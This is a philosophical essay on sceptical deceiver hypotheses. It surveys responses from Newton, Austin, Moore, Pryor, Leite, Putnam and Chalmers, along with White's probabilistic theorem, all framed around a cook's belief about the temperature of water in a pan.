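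The sceptic's argument may be persuasive because people are reluctant to count negative conclusions reached by reasoning as knowledge, which has little to do with deceivers. John Turri (2015), in *Skeptical appeal*, gave 607 people a story about either a parked car or a zoo animal. The character reached a positive conclusion ("my car is in C8") or a negative one ("my car hasn't been stolen"), either by looking or by reasoning from past experience. The two stories gave similar results. When the character had looked, 21% of participants denied that a positive conclusion was knowledge and 27% denied it of a negative one. When the character had only reasoned, the figures rose to 43% and 71%.

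These judgements can't simply reflect the risk of error. An animal that is a jaguar is not a leopard, so "it is not a leopard" is at least as likely to be true as "it is a jaguar". Turri then asked 305 other people about a zoo-goer who stays at home and reasons about the animal from ten years of visits. Of those who read that the animal had always been a jaguar, 53% denied that she knew it was a jaguar today, and 67% denied that she knew it wasn't a leopard. Of those who read that it had never been a jaguar, 72% denied that she knew it wasn't one today. That last conclusion doesn't involve a lookalike or a trick, yet people were just as likely to deny that she knew it.

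"No being is misleading me" is also a negative conclusion that nobody can reach by looking. People might refuse to call it knowledge for the same reason they refuse in the jaguar story, in which case a general bias would explain part of the appeal of the sceptic's second premise. But none of these experiments used a demon, and a bias in favour of a premise doesn't make it false. The experiments also didn't test whether a plain "she knows" includes an unstated exception. Participants would have agreed that John knows the table is red whether or not they had such an exception in mind.

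### The word and the evidence

Even if Lewis is right about "know", the cook may still want to know how confident to be. Lewis admits that science is about eliminating possibilities and changing beliefs accordingly, and that talk of knowledge is only a quick and sloppy way to report this. He says a juror should care about how strongly to believe in the suspect's guilt, not about whether the jury counts as knowing it.

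Someone who ignores the possibility of a deceiver reports how probable the conclusion is assuming there is no deceiver. As the earlier calculation showed, that figure is almost exactly right when a deceiver is very unlikely and far too high when one is likely. Its accuracy doesn't depend on what the cook's guests are talking about.

Under Lewis's Rule of Belief, the cook may not ignore a possibility that she *ought* to take seriously. But a sceptic who argues from underdetermination says that she has no better reason to believe in the real world than in a narrow deceiver. If that is correct, she ought to take the deceiver very seriously, and so may not ignore it even if nobody in her kitchen has ever mentioned one. Lewis needs some independent reason for her to give the deceiver a low credence, and his rules for ignoring possibilities do not provide one.

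## The case for evidence first: a deceiver counts only when there is reason to suspect one

The most common answer to the cook's guest is that nothing suggests a being is misleading her, so she need not allow for one. This would give Lewis the reason he needs to let her ignore the deceiver, but people mean different things by it. Some mean it as a rule for conducting inquiry, some as a theory of what justifies a belief, and some as a warning about which hypotheses deserve attention.

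### Newton's invisible hand

Isaac Newton faced an objection about a hidden manipulator in 1713, while he was preparing the second edition of his *Principia*. He argued there that the sun and the planets attract each other, relying on his third law of motion, which implies that if the sun pulls on a planet, the planet pulls equally on the sun. As Biener explains in *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi*, Newton's editor, Roger Cotes, asked him to imagine an "invisible hand" pushing the planet towards the sun. The reaction would then act on the hand, and the planet need not pull on the sun.

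Newton replied that the phenomena gave no evidence of a hand. Experiments supported the third law for bodies in contact, and he extended it to the heavens by induction. He admitted he could not prove the extension in advance, but he did not think a merely possible exception was a reason to give it up. He later developed this thought into his fourth rule of reasoning, which he added to the third edition of *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* in 1726. Under this rule, investigators should regard conclusions drawn by induction as "accurately or very nearly true", whatever contrary hypotheses anyone may imagine, until new phenomena make them more accurate or "liable to exceptions". Otherwise, he says, people could evade any inductive argument by inventing a hypothesis.

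Newton also discussed how to word a conclusion, in a passage from his *Opticks* that Biener quotes. If the phenomena show no exception, the conclusion "may be pronounced generally". If a later experiment reveals an exception, investigators should then state the conclusion with that exception. This rule suggests that the cook should say the water is at 80 degrees, and add "unless a being is deliberately misleading us" only when something she observes gives her cause to.

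Newton's rule concerns how investigators should treat a conclusion, not whether it is true. It allows for later revision, as when physicists replaced Newton's account of gravity with Einstein's. It is less clear why anyone should trust the rule. Biener argues that all Newton's rules defend the idea that nature is simple and orderly because God made it so. If so, Newton relied on God much as Descartes did. An atheist can say instead that science would be impossible without some such rule, because somebody can always imagine a deceiver. That is a good reason to follow the rule, but it is not evidence against a deceiver, because it would be equally good if one existed.

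### Doubts that need a reason

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), C. S. Peirce argued that Descartes's attempt to doubt everything was self-deception and a waste of effort, like going to Constantinople by way of the North Pole. We have to start with the beliefs we actually have, many of which it has never occurred to us to question, and a follower of Descartes will not be satisfied until he has recovered them all. People do sometimes find later that they should doubt something they began by believing, but they then have "a positive reason" for the doubt and do not need Descartes's maxim.

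Peirce also wanted philosophers to rely on many arguments, as the successful sciences do, rather than on a single conclusive one. He compared such reasoning to a cable, which can be strong even if its fibres are slender, whereas a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The cook has evidence of this kind in the thermometer, the steam, the sound of the pan and the way an egg sets. If five independent signs each had a one in ten chance of misleading her, the chance that all five did would be one in 100,000. But extra signs, like the extra words in Descartes's cipher, protect her only against chance. Peirce's only answer to the deceiver is his demand for a positive reason for doubt.

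The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin worked out what this demand involves in *Other Minds* (1946), the source of the goldfinch example. If someone identifies a goldfinch by its red head, a critic who says "that's not enough" must have a specific gap in mind, such as that woodpeckers have red heads too. "Enough is enough: it doesn't mean everything," Austin writes. The evidence must exclude competing descriptions, within reason and for present purposes, but it need not show that the bird isn't stuffed. A critic who asks whether the goldfinch is real must have some reason to suggest that it might be fake in a particular way. People have recognised procedures for settling such questions.

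Austin thinks philosophers cause trouble by asking "Is it a real table?" without saying what might be wrong with it. He compares them to a conjuror who asks a member of the audience to confirm that a hat is perfectly ordinary. The volunteer agrees uneasily, having no idea what to guard against.

Austin thinks nobody should say "I know it is so, but I may be wrong," just as nobody should say "I promise I will, but I may fail." Someone who has a concrete reason to expect failure ought not to promise. But everyone is a weak human being, and adding "but I may fail" for that reason would matter no more than adding "D.V.", short for the Latin for "God willing". The cook's qualifier looks like another "D.V.", since she could attach it to anything she says and her guest would learn nothing from it about this particular pan. Suspecting her brother is different, because Austin allows for suspicions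 of deceit when the deceit is intelligible and has a motive that people can look into.

A sceptic can reply, as with the jurors who never mention demons, that Austin has described only when it is appropriate to raise a doubt. His point is stronger as an account of what the cook should say than of what she knows.

### Surer of a hand than of an argument

G. E. Moore reversed the sceptic's argument because he was more certain that he had a hand than he was of any premise a sceptic could use to show that he didn't know it. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on this kind of reversal, calls it the "Moorean shift" and suggests thinking of it in terms of prior probabilities.

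Suppose the cook finds each of two sceptical premises 90% likely, is 99% sure that she knows she has hands, and has treated these three claims as independent. She then sees that they can't all be true, so she must rule out that combination, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.8019. The remaining possibilities had a total probability of 0.1981, and she knows she has hands in 0.1881 of it. Her new credence that she knows it is therefore 0.1881/0.1981, or about 0.95. Her credence that both premises are true falls from 0.81 to about 0.04. But if she had started only 80% sure that she knows she has hands, the same calculation would leave her at about 0.43, so she would think it more likely that she doesn't know it.

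So Moore's reply works only for someone entitled to be very confident at the start, but fanatics are very confident too. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's criticism of Alvin Plantinga on this point. Plantinga compares a Christian who believes in the resurrection by faith to a person who is accused of a crime on convincing evidence but remembers not having done it. In his view, neither has to give way to the contrary evidence. He even suggests that people whose faith includes a literal biblical chronology could regard all the evidence against it as misleading. Moore's defenders need to explain why confidence that one has a hand is better founded than that.

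Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, doubts that anyone can refute the sceptic using only premises the sceptic would accept, and aims instead to show the rest of us how to resist the sceptic's argument. On his view, which he calls dogmatism, when it perceptually seems to you that something is so, you have some justification for believing it, and this justification doesn't depend on your being justified in believing anything else. You don't need evidence that your eyes are reliable or that no demon is at work. Having the experience is enough, even if you don't think about it. The justification is defeasible, meaning that further information can undermine it. If the cook learned that someone had put a hallucinogen in her wine, she could no longer take what she saw at face value.

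Pryor argues against the assumption that experience can justify a belief only if we have *independent* reason to reject hypotheses such as the demon. Some beliefs do need independent support. If a detective's case against the butler assumes that the murderer was left-handed, the detective can't use the butler's guilt to show this. The sceptic thinks that all our perceptual beliefs depend on "no demon is deceiving me" in the same way, but Pryor denies this. He also asks why it should not be reasonable to assume there is no demon when we have no evidence of one. Justified beliefs can be false, so even a demon's victim could be justified in assuming there is no demon.

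Dogmatism supports the cook's belief about the water only indirectly. Pryor points out that a driver's belief that the tank is empty rests on the belief that the gauge reads "E". In the same way, the cook's experience justifies her in believing that the column stands at 80, but her belief about the water also depends on her reasons for trusting the thermometer. Those reasons may go back to many earlier experiences, each of which gave her some justification by default. This default justification therefore protects her directly against the suggestion that a being is altering her vision, but only indirectly against the suggestion that a being is holding up the column.

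Crispin Wright, a critic of dogmatism, thinks the cook does need some right to assume there is no deceiver, but can have it without evidence. In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Wright (2007) calls this kind of rational warrant "entitlement". Another critic, Roger White, has argued that Pryor's default conflicts with the rules of probability.

### One suspect in a million

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the guest had no good reason to bring up the deceiver. Yudkowsky and Vladimir_Nesov describe the fallacy of singling out a hypothesis for attention without enough evidence to justify it in *Privileging The Hypothesis*. In their example, the police of Largeville, a town of a million people, are investigating a stabbing with few or no clues. One detective suggests considering whether Mortimer Q. Snodgrass did it. Snodgrass could have done it, but so could anybody else in town, and the detective has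 no reason to pick him.

The evidence the detective has left out can be measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds on a hypothesis. Suppose one inhabitant is guilty and everyone is equally suspect at first.

| Bits of evidence against Snodgrass | Odds that he did it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999,999 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | about 1 to 977 | 0.001 |
| 20 | about 1.05 to 1 | 0.51 |
| 27 | about 134 to 1 | 0.993 |

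The police need about 20 bits of evidence to get from a million names to an even chance that Snodgrass is the murderer, and only about seven more to be 99% sure. The detective has skipped the first step, which requires most of the evidence.

Skipping this work can mislead the police later. Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy, and of the three, only Snodgrass has brown hair. A witness then reports that the murderer had brown hair. If the police have been discussing only these three people, the case may look solved. But if 400,000 of the inhabitants have brown hair, the report provides only about 1.3 bits of evidence, and Snodgrass is still one suspect among 400,000.

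Philosophers discuss the demon because Descartes wrote about it, and even he said he had no reason to believe in a deceiving God. The guest could just as well have suggested a well-meaning angel who makes mistakes, or a being who deceives only cooks. If there are very many such hypotheses, and nothing favours any one of them, each deserves very little credence.

However, this argument works better against a particular deceiver than against the qualifier. "A being is deliberately misleading us" is more like "someone on the north side of town did it" than "Snodgrass did it". It covers every possible deceiver with every possible motive, so its probability is the sum of all of theirs. Also, the police can count the inhabitants of Largeville, but nobody has a list of all the possible causes of our experience. The example shows why one hypothesis picked from a huge number should start with a low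 probability, but not how low the starting probability should be for deceivers as a class.

### Answering the demon with facts

Adam Leite thinks the cook can tell her guest that no demon is deceiving her, because there are no demons. In *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, Leite (2009) starts with all our everyday beliefs and asks whether anything in our ordinary ways of giving and judging reasons would lead us from there to scepticism. One of those beliefs is that there are no evil demons, and he thinks he has good reasons for it. So when the sceptic offers the premise that Leite doesn't know he isn't a demon's victim, Leite rejects it as false.

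He compares the sceptic's argument to this one: if we are in the twenty-first century, the year is after 1999; the year is not after 1999; therefore we are not in the twenty-first century. The argument is valid, but it gives nobody any reason to doubt what century it is.

The reply seems too easy, and most philosophers would say that it isn't allowed. Leite asks them to explain what is wrong with it.

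### A deceiver who leaves no trace

The victim of a perfect deceiver would see no sign of deception and would believe there was no deceiver, so our finding no sign of one seems to prove nothing. Leite answers that a belief can be knowledge even if we would have held it had it been false. For example, we can know that ice cubes left on a hot patio have melted, even though we would still believe this if they hadn't.

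Like Williamson, Leite denies that a demon's victim would have the same evidence as we do. Suppose that when he is drunk he slurs his words but is convinced that he doesn't. It does not follow that when he is sober he has no evidence that he is speaking clearly. Similarly, he counts the fact that there are no demons as part of his evidence, and a victim could not have that evidence because it would not be a fact.

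The comparison with drunkenness is persuasive because we already accept that the speaker is sober. A sceptic who argues from underdetermination asks what entitles the cook to think she is like the sober speaker and not the drunk one. Telling her that she has better evidence if she is like the sober speaker doesn't help. Leite has shown that the sceptic can't simply assume that our evidence is neutral, but he has not given the cook a way to check that it isn't.

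Someone who follows Newton's rule has less to explain, because the rule never required them to look for Cotes's hand. The hand would have left no trace except the planet's motion, and Newton set it aside without claiming to have looked for it and found nothing.

### Does the answer beg the question?

Leite grants that his answer in some sense assumes what the sceptic denies, but he doesn't think this is a fault. If somebody tells you that you know nothing about George W. Bush's gender, because Bush might be a woman engaged in a massive and successful deception, you are fully entitled to reply "Don't be ridiculous; Bush is a man," even if that doesn't persuade them. Someone can't stop you from using what you know about a subject merely by claiming that you know nothing about it. But if you had good reason to suspect the deception, you would have to set aside any evidence it would have corrupted.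 So the cook can't appeal to the thermometer reading after her brother confesses to rigging the thermometer.

Stroud's regress seemed to show that the cook could never know she was undeceived, because any test would help her only if she already knew she was. Pryor and Leite reply that this confuses a condition with a precondition. Leite knows that he is on his university's graduate faculty and that he may serve on doctoral committees. He also knows that nobody can have one status without the other, so he plausibly can't know either fact unless he knows both. This is not a vicious circle, because he doesn't have to know one of them first. In the same way, the cook may not be able to know anything about her kitchen without knowing that no demon is deceiving her, or to know that without knowing other things about the world.

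The objector therefore needs a stronger requirement. Perhaps, if a hypothesis would make us unreliable about a whole subject, we may believe nothing about that subject until we have grounds from outside it for rejecting the hypothesis. Leite tests this with the hypothesis that everyone with a brunet parent is very bad at evaluating evidence and has badly distorted senses. Leite has a brunet parent. If the hypothesis were true, he would be unreliable about everything he might cite against it, including what he sees, so he has no outside grounds for rejecting it. Yet surely he may dismiss it, because there is no reason to believe it. Anyone who agrees has to explain why Leite may not dismiss the demon for the same reason.

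This is Leite's best argument, and it is hard to see how a sceptic who claims to apply only everyday standards could answer it. But Leite leaves open whether scepticism might be true for some other reason. A sceptic could still insist that everyday standards are too lenient, both about the children of brunets and about demons.

Leite rejects one way of arguing against the demon. According to PhilPapers' *Dogmatist and Moorean Replies to Skepticism*, such replies use our justification for a simple belief, such as that we have hands, to reject the skeptic's premise that we have no justification for believing we are not massively deceived. Leite thinks nobody should use this argument to conclude for the first time that we are not massively deceived. Someone with no opinion about whether Bush is a disguised woman should not reason that Bush looks like a man, is therefore a man, and is therefore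 not a disguised woman, because the reasoner knows that a disguise would make Bush's appearance misleading. Leite's own reply is more like that of a man who reads in a fortune cookie that his wife doesn't love him. He already believes that she does, and he dismisses the message because she shows him every day.

### No evidence for is not evidence against

A lack of evidence for a deceiver leaves the hypothesis at whatever probability it had to begin with, so it is not evidence against it. For example, when the police know nothing about Snodgrass in particular, they should put the odds at a million to one against his guilt, but only because the town is so large. If the murderer had to be one of two people in a locked house, and the police knew nothing more about either, each would have a one-half probability of being guilty.

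Leite accepts something similar. If all you know is that a kind of event is very unusual, you can say that one is probably not happening now, but you should not conclude that it isn't. He thinks you can conclude that it isn't if you know the circumstances well enough to see that nothing favours the hypothesis. He believes we know this about demons. But we know it only by relying on what we know about the world, so his answer is no stronger than his case that we may rely on that knowledge.

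Newton and Austin can concede the objection because they are concerned with how investigators should treat a conclusion and what speakers should add to it. Wright can concede it too, because the entitlement he describes isn't meant to come from evidence. The objection is a serious problem only for someone who says that the cook's *credence* in a deceiver should be tiny because she has no evidence for one. That person still has to explain why the credence was tiny to begin with.

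### Hypotheses that somebody believes

Undergraduates often ask why the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis should threaten anything they believe, when the philosophers who discuss it don't think there is any real chance that it is true. The philosopher Bryan Frances answers for the sceptic that, to take scepticism seriously, it is enough to find two claims plausible: that knowing about your hands requires you to do something to neutralise the vat hypothesis, and that you can't do it. Neither claim implies that anyone is likely to be in a vat, so the sceptic can agree that no sane person believes the hypothesis.

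But Frances thinks the students have noticed a real difference. Some hypotheses that conflict with common sense are "live", because well-informed people have examined the evidence and accept them. Some philosophers and scientists hold that physical objects have no colours, and some philosophers hold that beliefs don't exist. If both groups are right, the tomato on the cook's table isn't red, and she doesn't believe that it is. Frances argues that when people have heard of these hypotheses and can't answer the experts who accept them, the hypotheses threaten their knowledge in a way that the demon does not.

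His contrast makes the demand for evidence more precise. The cook can't dismiss the colour theorists just because their view is strange, since the considered judgement of experts is some reason to take a view seriously, even if most other experts reject it. The demon hypothesis has no such support. If a well-supported theory implied that most observers like her are deceived, the hypothesis would gain some support, and the cook would have the positive reason for doubt that Peirce asked for.

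## The case that a deceiver would leave most beliefs true

Sceptics and most of their critics agree that if a being had produced all the cook's experiences, her belief about the water would be false. Some philosophers think it would still be true. If they are right, the qualifier isn't needed to cover a deceiver who controls everything a person ever experiences.

The claim that a deceiver would leave most beliefs true depends on how one describes the deceiver. If we stipulate that the cook's beliefs are false, then they are false. But if we stipulate only that a being causes all her experiences in order to make her believe falsehoods, the being might not succeed.

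### Bouwsma's paper flowers

In "Descartes' Evil Genius" (1949), the American philosopher O. K. Bouwsma tells of a demon who tries twice to deceive a young man called Tom. The blog post *Bouwsma* (2019) quotes the story at length. The demon first makes a world entirely out of paper, including the flowers on Tom's table and his girlfriend Milly. Tom discovers the trick because he can tell flowers from paper. So the demon destroys everything and makes Tom go on seeing, smelling and touching as before. Tom thinks he is admiring the flowers and kissing Milly, but nothing is there.

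The demon then whispers "Flowers?" in Tom's mind, and eventually tells him that there are none. When Tom doesn't understand, the demon puts the flowers in front of a mirror. The demon calls the reflection a "thin" illusion, since Tom can see it but not smell or touch it. The flowers on the table, he says, are a "thick" illusion, which Tom can see, smell and touch but the demon cannot "cerpicio". Bouwsma invented this word for an extra sense that only the demon has, which perceives things as they are in themselves. Tom answers that the demon doesn't mean by "illusion" or "flowers" what people mean by them. He says a deceiver must "learn the language of those" he is to deceive.

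Bouwsma sides with Tom. People do not use the word "illusion" for a failure that only a demon's private sense could detect, so he concludes that the demon has deceived nobody.

David Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018), agrees that the demon fails but rejects Bouwsma's reason. He argues that we can make sense of an illusion that nobody can discover, and he seems right. A person blind from birth can be wrong about the colour of a coat, even though only other people have the sense that would reveal the mistake. Tom might be in the same position with the demon. Someone who thinks Tom's beliefs are true needs to explain what makes them true, not just why Tom could never find out otherwise.

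### Putnam's brain in a vat

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, offered an answer in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), based on how words refer to things. Under his "causal constraint", a term refers to a thing only if the two have an appropriate causal connection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* explains this with the example of an ant that accidentally draws a picture of Winston Churchill in the sand. Few people would say that the ant had referred to Churchill. The connection can be indirect, so someone who has never been near a volcano can still talk about volcanoes because they have dealt with mountains and fire.

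Putnam then imagines a brain that has always been in a vat, stimulated by automatic machinery that arose by cosmic coincidence. His example contains no deceiver, which matters because a scientist who had seen real trees might have passed the word "tree" on to the brain with its usual reference.

1. The brain has had no causal contact with real brains or vats, or with anything in terms of which it could describe them.
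2. So its words "brain" and "vat" do not refer to real brains and vats. If they refer to anything, it is to whatever causes its experiences of brains and vats, such as features of the machine's program.
3. The brain is not a brain in a vat in that sense, because in the life it experiences it has a body and walks about.
4. So when the brain says "I am a brain in a vat", it says something false, if it says anything.
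5. Anyone who is not a brain in a vat also says something false with that sentence.
6. So the sentence is false whichever of the two I am.

Putnam calls the supposition that we have always been brains in vats "self-refuting". He compares it to "I do not exist", which is false whenever anyone says it.

A side remark of Putnam's is more useful to the cook than his conclusion. He suggests that the brain may be right when it thinks "There is a tree in front of me", because what its word "tree" refers to may well be present. Likewise, someone who has been deceived all their life and says the water is at 80 degrees could be saying something true about the machine.

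Critics question whether the argument shows the cook that she is not a brain in a vat. She can get from "my sentence is false" to "I am not a brain in a vat" only if she knows that her sentence means that she is a brain in a vat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*, some philosophers object that she can't know this without already knowing whether she speaks English or the vat's version of it. Others reply that people may always use their own words to say what those words mean, whichever language they speak.

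But the brain may go through the same argument. Briesen (2008), in *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, sees no fault in that. The brain would correctly conclude, in its own language, that it is not what *it* calls a brain in a vat. This answers the charge that the argument proves something false, but the cook still learns little from it. She and the brain would use the same words and both reach a true conclusion, so she cannot tell from the words which of the two she is.

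Chalmers has two further objections to the claim that the brain's ordinary beliefs are true. First, a word does not refer to something merely because that thing causes people to use it. Early chemists explained burning by a substance they called phlogiston. A process involving oxygen caused their talk of phlogiston, but we say that phlogiston never existed rather than that the word referred to that process. The brain's word "tree" might likewise refer to nothing. Second, the meanings of words such as "three", "see" and "philosopher" do not seem to depend on the speaker's surroundings as the meanings of "water" and "tree" do. If the brain thinks "I can see three objects", Putnam's theory gives us no reason to reinterpret the thought as one about a computer program, and the thought may be false.

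### Whatever plays the role of water

In an earlier essay, *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), Chalmers answers a version of the closure argument that challenges his belief that he is in Tucson by raising the possibility that he is in a "matrix", a lifelong computer simulation. He argues that being in a matrix would not make this belief false. On his view, someone who discovered that they had always lived in a simulation would learn something surprising about what Tucson is made of, but could go on believing that they lived there.

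His 2018 paper supports this with structuralism, the view that claims about physical things are equivalent to claims about structure, meaning how things affect one another and our experience. "Mass", for example, means whatever plays the mass role. It is the property that makes things hard to accelerate, subjects them to gravity and normally makes them feel heavy. One can therefore replace the word with a description of the role. Applied to "the water in the pan is at 80 degrees", the method gives something like this:

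∃x ∃φ [W(x) & T(φ) & φ(x) = 80]

Here ∃ means "there is", W(x) means that x plays the role of the water in the pan, and T(φ) means that the quantity φ plays the role of temperature in degrees. The formula says that something plays the water's role, some quantity plays the temperature role, and the quantity has the value 80 for that thing. It leaves open what the thing consists of. The main argument has two premises:

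1. Every physical claim is equivalent to a structural claim of this kind.
2. If a positive physical claim is true in an ordinary world, the equivalent structural claim is also true in a simulation, dream or demon's invention that contains a complete model of that world.
3. Therefore every positive physical claim that is true in the ordinary world is also true in the modelled one.

The second premise relies on what the deceiver would have to do. A computer that fully simulated the kitchen would hold data for the pan, the stove and the water, and the stove's values would cause the value for the water's temperature to rise. A demon would need to keep track of the same things in his mind, and his ideas of them would have to interact as the things themselves would. If our world is produced this way, water is made of a demon's ideas, and it is still true that the pan contains water at 80 degrees.

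One objection is that a simulated building is not heavy. The Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms, while a perfect simulation of it might run on a few grams of circuitry. Chalmers answers that "mass" refers to whatever plays the mass role *for us*. If we live outside any simulation, that is an ordinary physical property, which the simulated building lacks. If we have always lived in a simulation, mass has always been a computational property, and the building we visit in New York has 331 million kilograms of it. He compares mass to heat, which turned out to be the motion of molecules but could have turned out to be something else.

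The simulated world would also differ from the ordinary picture in that its laws would not be guaranteed to hold and someone might switch it off. But Chalmers points out that if physicists found that the laws of gravity hold only in special circumstances, or that a god sustains them, nobody would say that things have no mass.

Space is the hardest case for Chalmers. Many people feel that they know what it means for a pan to be in front of them, and that it means more than that some quantity plays the role of distance. Chalmers thinks we may well have such a concept of space, but that modern physics already gives us reason to doubt that anything satisfies it. In relativity, lengths depend on the observer's frame of reference, and in some theories space is not fundamental, yet it can still be true that someone is six feet tall.

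The comparison with relativity has a weakness. In a computer, the data for the pan and for the stove under it might sit at opposite ends of a building. Someone who thinks that "the pan is on the stove" describes how near the two really are will find this much harder to accept than relativity. Chalmers can reply that in such a world nearness is just whatever makes the stove heat the pan. Accepting his view depends largely on accepting that reply.

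### Deceivers who would still succeed

The arguments of structuralists and followers of Putnam both apply only if the deception has lasted a long time. Suppose someone moved the cook's brain to a vat last night. Her words would still refer to the pans and water she grew up with, so "the water is at 80 degrees" would now be false. Briesen imagines a brain put in a vat five minutes ago, after which the Earth was destroyed. Its belief that there is a tiger in front of it is false, but its belief that a keeper petted the tiger at Berlin Zoo last week could still be true. Chalmers allows that a recent victim is wrong about the present scene but right that Paris is in France. If the cook's words eventually came to refer to features of the machine, as Putnam's theory might suggest, her beliefs about her surroundings would become true again without her noticing any change.

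A deceiver who interferes with a single experiment would also succeed. If a being keeps the thermometer at 80 degrees while the water is cold, the belief that the water is at 80 degrees is false, whatever water is made of, because nothing plays the role of water at that temperature. Chalmers sets such cases aside and admits that a sceptic may be able to use them to cast doubt on all our beliefs, one at a time.

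Even in a lifelong, complete simulation, beliefs about other minds could be false. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, imagines a simulation in which everyone else is the output of a huge look-up table, a program that stores a ready-made response for every situation. Following an argument of Ned Block's, Helton holds that such people would have no mental life. We might still call our trains trains if we learned that a look-up table ran them, but if we learned that one produced all of a friend's laughter and conversation, we would conclude that the friend had never felt joy.

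If other people had no experiences or intentions, many of our beliefs would be false. The cook's guests would not enjoy their eggs, and nobody else would love dancing. Many actions also require an intention, so a child moving sand on the beach would not be building a sandcastle, and the Normans would not have created a feudal system in England. Chalmers agrees that his argument does not show that other people have experiences. He claims only that there could be a square object in front of him even if they had none.

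He is more optimistic about a being who created us recently with all our memories in place. He suggests that the being would need a model of the past to produce such detailed and consistent memories, and that this model might make many of our beliefs true. This argument is less convincing than his account of the present. A being could plan the cook's memory of last night's dinner in detail even if she cooked nothing and nobody ate, just as a novelist can plan a character's childhood but begin the book when the character is forty. If the being only planned the dinner, her belief that it took place is false.

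### What lies behind the kitchen

Even the lifelong deceiver would make some beliefs false. Gaultier (2023) lists examples from Chalmers, including the beliefs that quarks are the bottom level of reality, that our universe is the ultimate one and that flowers are not digital. Chalmers regards these as mostly scientific or philosophical beliefs, and holds that everyday beliefs would still be true without them.

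Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026), thinks the loss matters more. He is not persuaded that beliefs about trees and tables would be true in a simulation, but he argues that even if they were, our methods would be unreliable when we conclude that there are no things, structures or layers of reality beyond those we have found. He can't rule out that the café where he is sitting is full of angels made of ectoplasm that never interact with ordinary matter, but he doesn't take the idea seriously. He thinks an unseen computer running the café deserves the same treatment. A lifelong simulation would therefore still be a sceptical scenario, because a sensible way of forming beliefs would lead us to false conclusions.

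Some negative beliefs can still be true in a simulation. If the cook says there is no salt in the water, she can be right, provided that nothing in the simulated pan plays the role of salt. But "nobody is producing my experiences" would be false, and that is what she would like to tell her guest. Chalmers accepts that we cannot know that we are not in a simulation, so although his argument lets her be right about the water in either world, she can't say which one she is in. She might reasonably care which it is, since a being who runs the world could change it tomorrow, and Chalmers doesn't claim to answer doubts about whether the future will resemble the past.

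If Chalmers is right, the cook can drop the qualifier for a being who has produced all her experiences from the start using a complete model of a world. Misleading people means leading them into error, and such a being, even if malicious, would not have misled her about the temperature of the water. She would still need the qualifier for a being who took over last night or who tampers only with her thermometer. She would also need it for beliefs about her guests' feelings, about a past that a being might have invented, and about whether anything lies behind the world she sees.

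The sceptic needs only a deceiver who started recently. A being who began deceiving a cook last night could give her exactly the experience she is having now, so the argument from underdetermination works as well with this being as with Descartes's demon, at least for her beliefs about what is on the stove this morning. Structuralism gives her no reason to think such a being is unlikely.

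## Can experience count against a deceiver?

The cook might still hope that her morning counts as evidence against a being who took over last night. The stove heats the water steadily, the thermometer reading fits the steam, and nothing flickers or freezes. Roger White has shown that no experience can lower the probability of a narrow deceiver, while Michael Huemer argues that ordinary experience is very strong evidence against a broad one. These claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of deceiver.

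### White's theorem

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, considers hypotheses on which we would be badly wrong but things would appear just as they do. Let D be a narrow deceiver hypothesis, and let E be the experience that the being gives the cook if D is true. D implies E, so the probability that D and E are both true is simply P(D). The definition of conditional probability then gives:

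P(D | E) = P(D and E) / P(E) = P(D) / P(E)

P(E) is at most 1, so dividing P(D) by it cannot produce a number smaller than P(D). The experience therefore never lowers the probability of D, and raises it whenever P(D) was above 0 and E was not already certain. This is why the painted mule became slightly more probable when the zoo visitor saw stripes.

A second result follows for any ordinary belief H that is incompatible with D:

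P(H | E) ≤ P(not-D | E) ≤ P(not-D)

The first step holds because H implies not-D, and nothing can be more probable than what it implies. The second step restates the result about D. Suppose D is the hypothesis that the cook is a handless victim who seems to see hands. She can end up 99.9% sure that she has hands only if, before looking, she was at least 99.9% sure that she was not such a victim.

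Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* retells a thought experiment that White uses to illustrate this. While you sleep, someone draws one of three cards at random and carries out the instruction on it. The instructions are to replace your hands with perfect fakes, to leave your hands alone, and to cut them off and leave the stumps. When you wake with your arms under the sheets, your credence that you do not have fake hands should be 2/3. You then lift an arm and seem to see a hand. This rules out the stumps, so your credences in real hands and in fake hands each rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Your credence that you do not have fake hands therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

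The effect is tiny when fakes are rare. *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) sets out another of White's examples, in which a woman walks by with her hands in her coat pockets and then waves. Suppose her town has 10,000 people, of whom 9,900 have real hands, 10 have perfect fakes and 90 have neither. The wave raises the probability that she has fake hands from 0.001 to 10/9,910, or about 0.00101. It also raises the probability that she has real hands from 0.99 to about 0.99899, just under the 0.999 probability, before she waved, that she didn't have fake hands.

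This is consistent with the likelihood ratio of 1 between the brain in a vat and the student whose life it copies. Experience never changes the odds between those two hypotheses, but it can make both more probable by eliminating others that implied a different experience.

### Trouble for dogmatists

According to Pryor's dogmatism, the cook's experience by itself gives her some justification for believing that she has hands. White's theorem counts against the natural further claim that the experience, through this belief, also justifies her in believing that she isn't a handless victim. Her credence that she isn't one should go down when she looks, so it is hard to see how looking could be her reason for believing it.

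Closure still holds, because "I am not a handless victim" is always at least as probable as "I have hands." But evidence for a claim is not always evidence for what the claim implies. Learning that a playing card is red doubles the probability that it is the ace of hearts. The ace of hearts is an ace, yet the card is no more likely to be an ace than it was before. White concludes that the cook's experience justifies her belief that she has hands only if she has independent justification for rejecting the sceptical alternatives.

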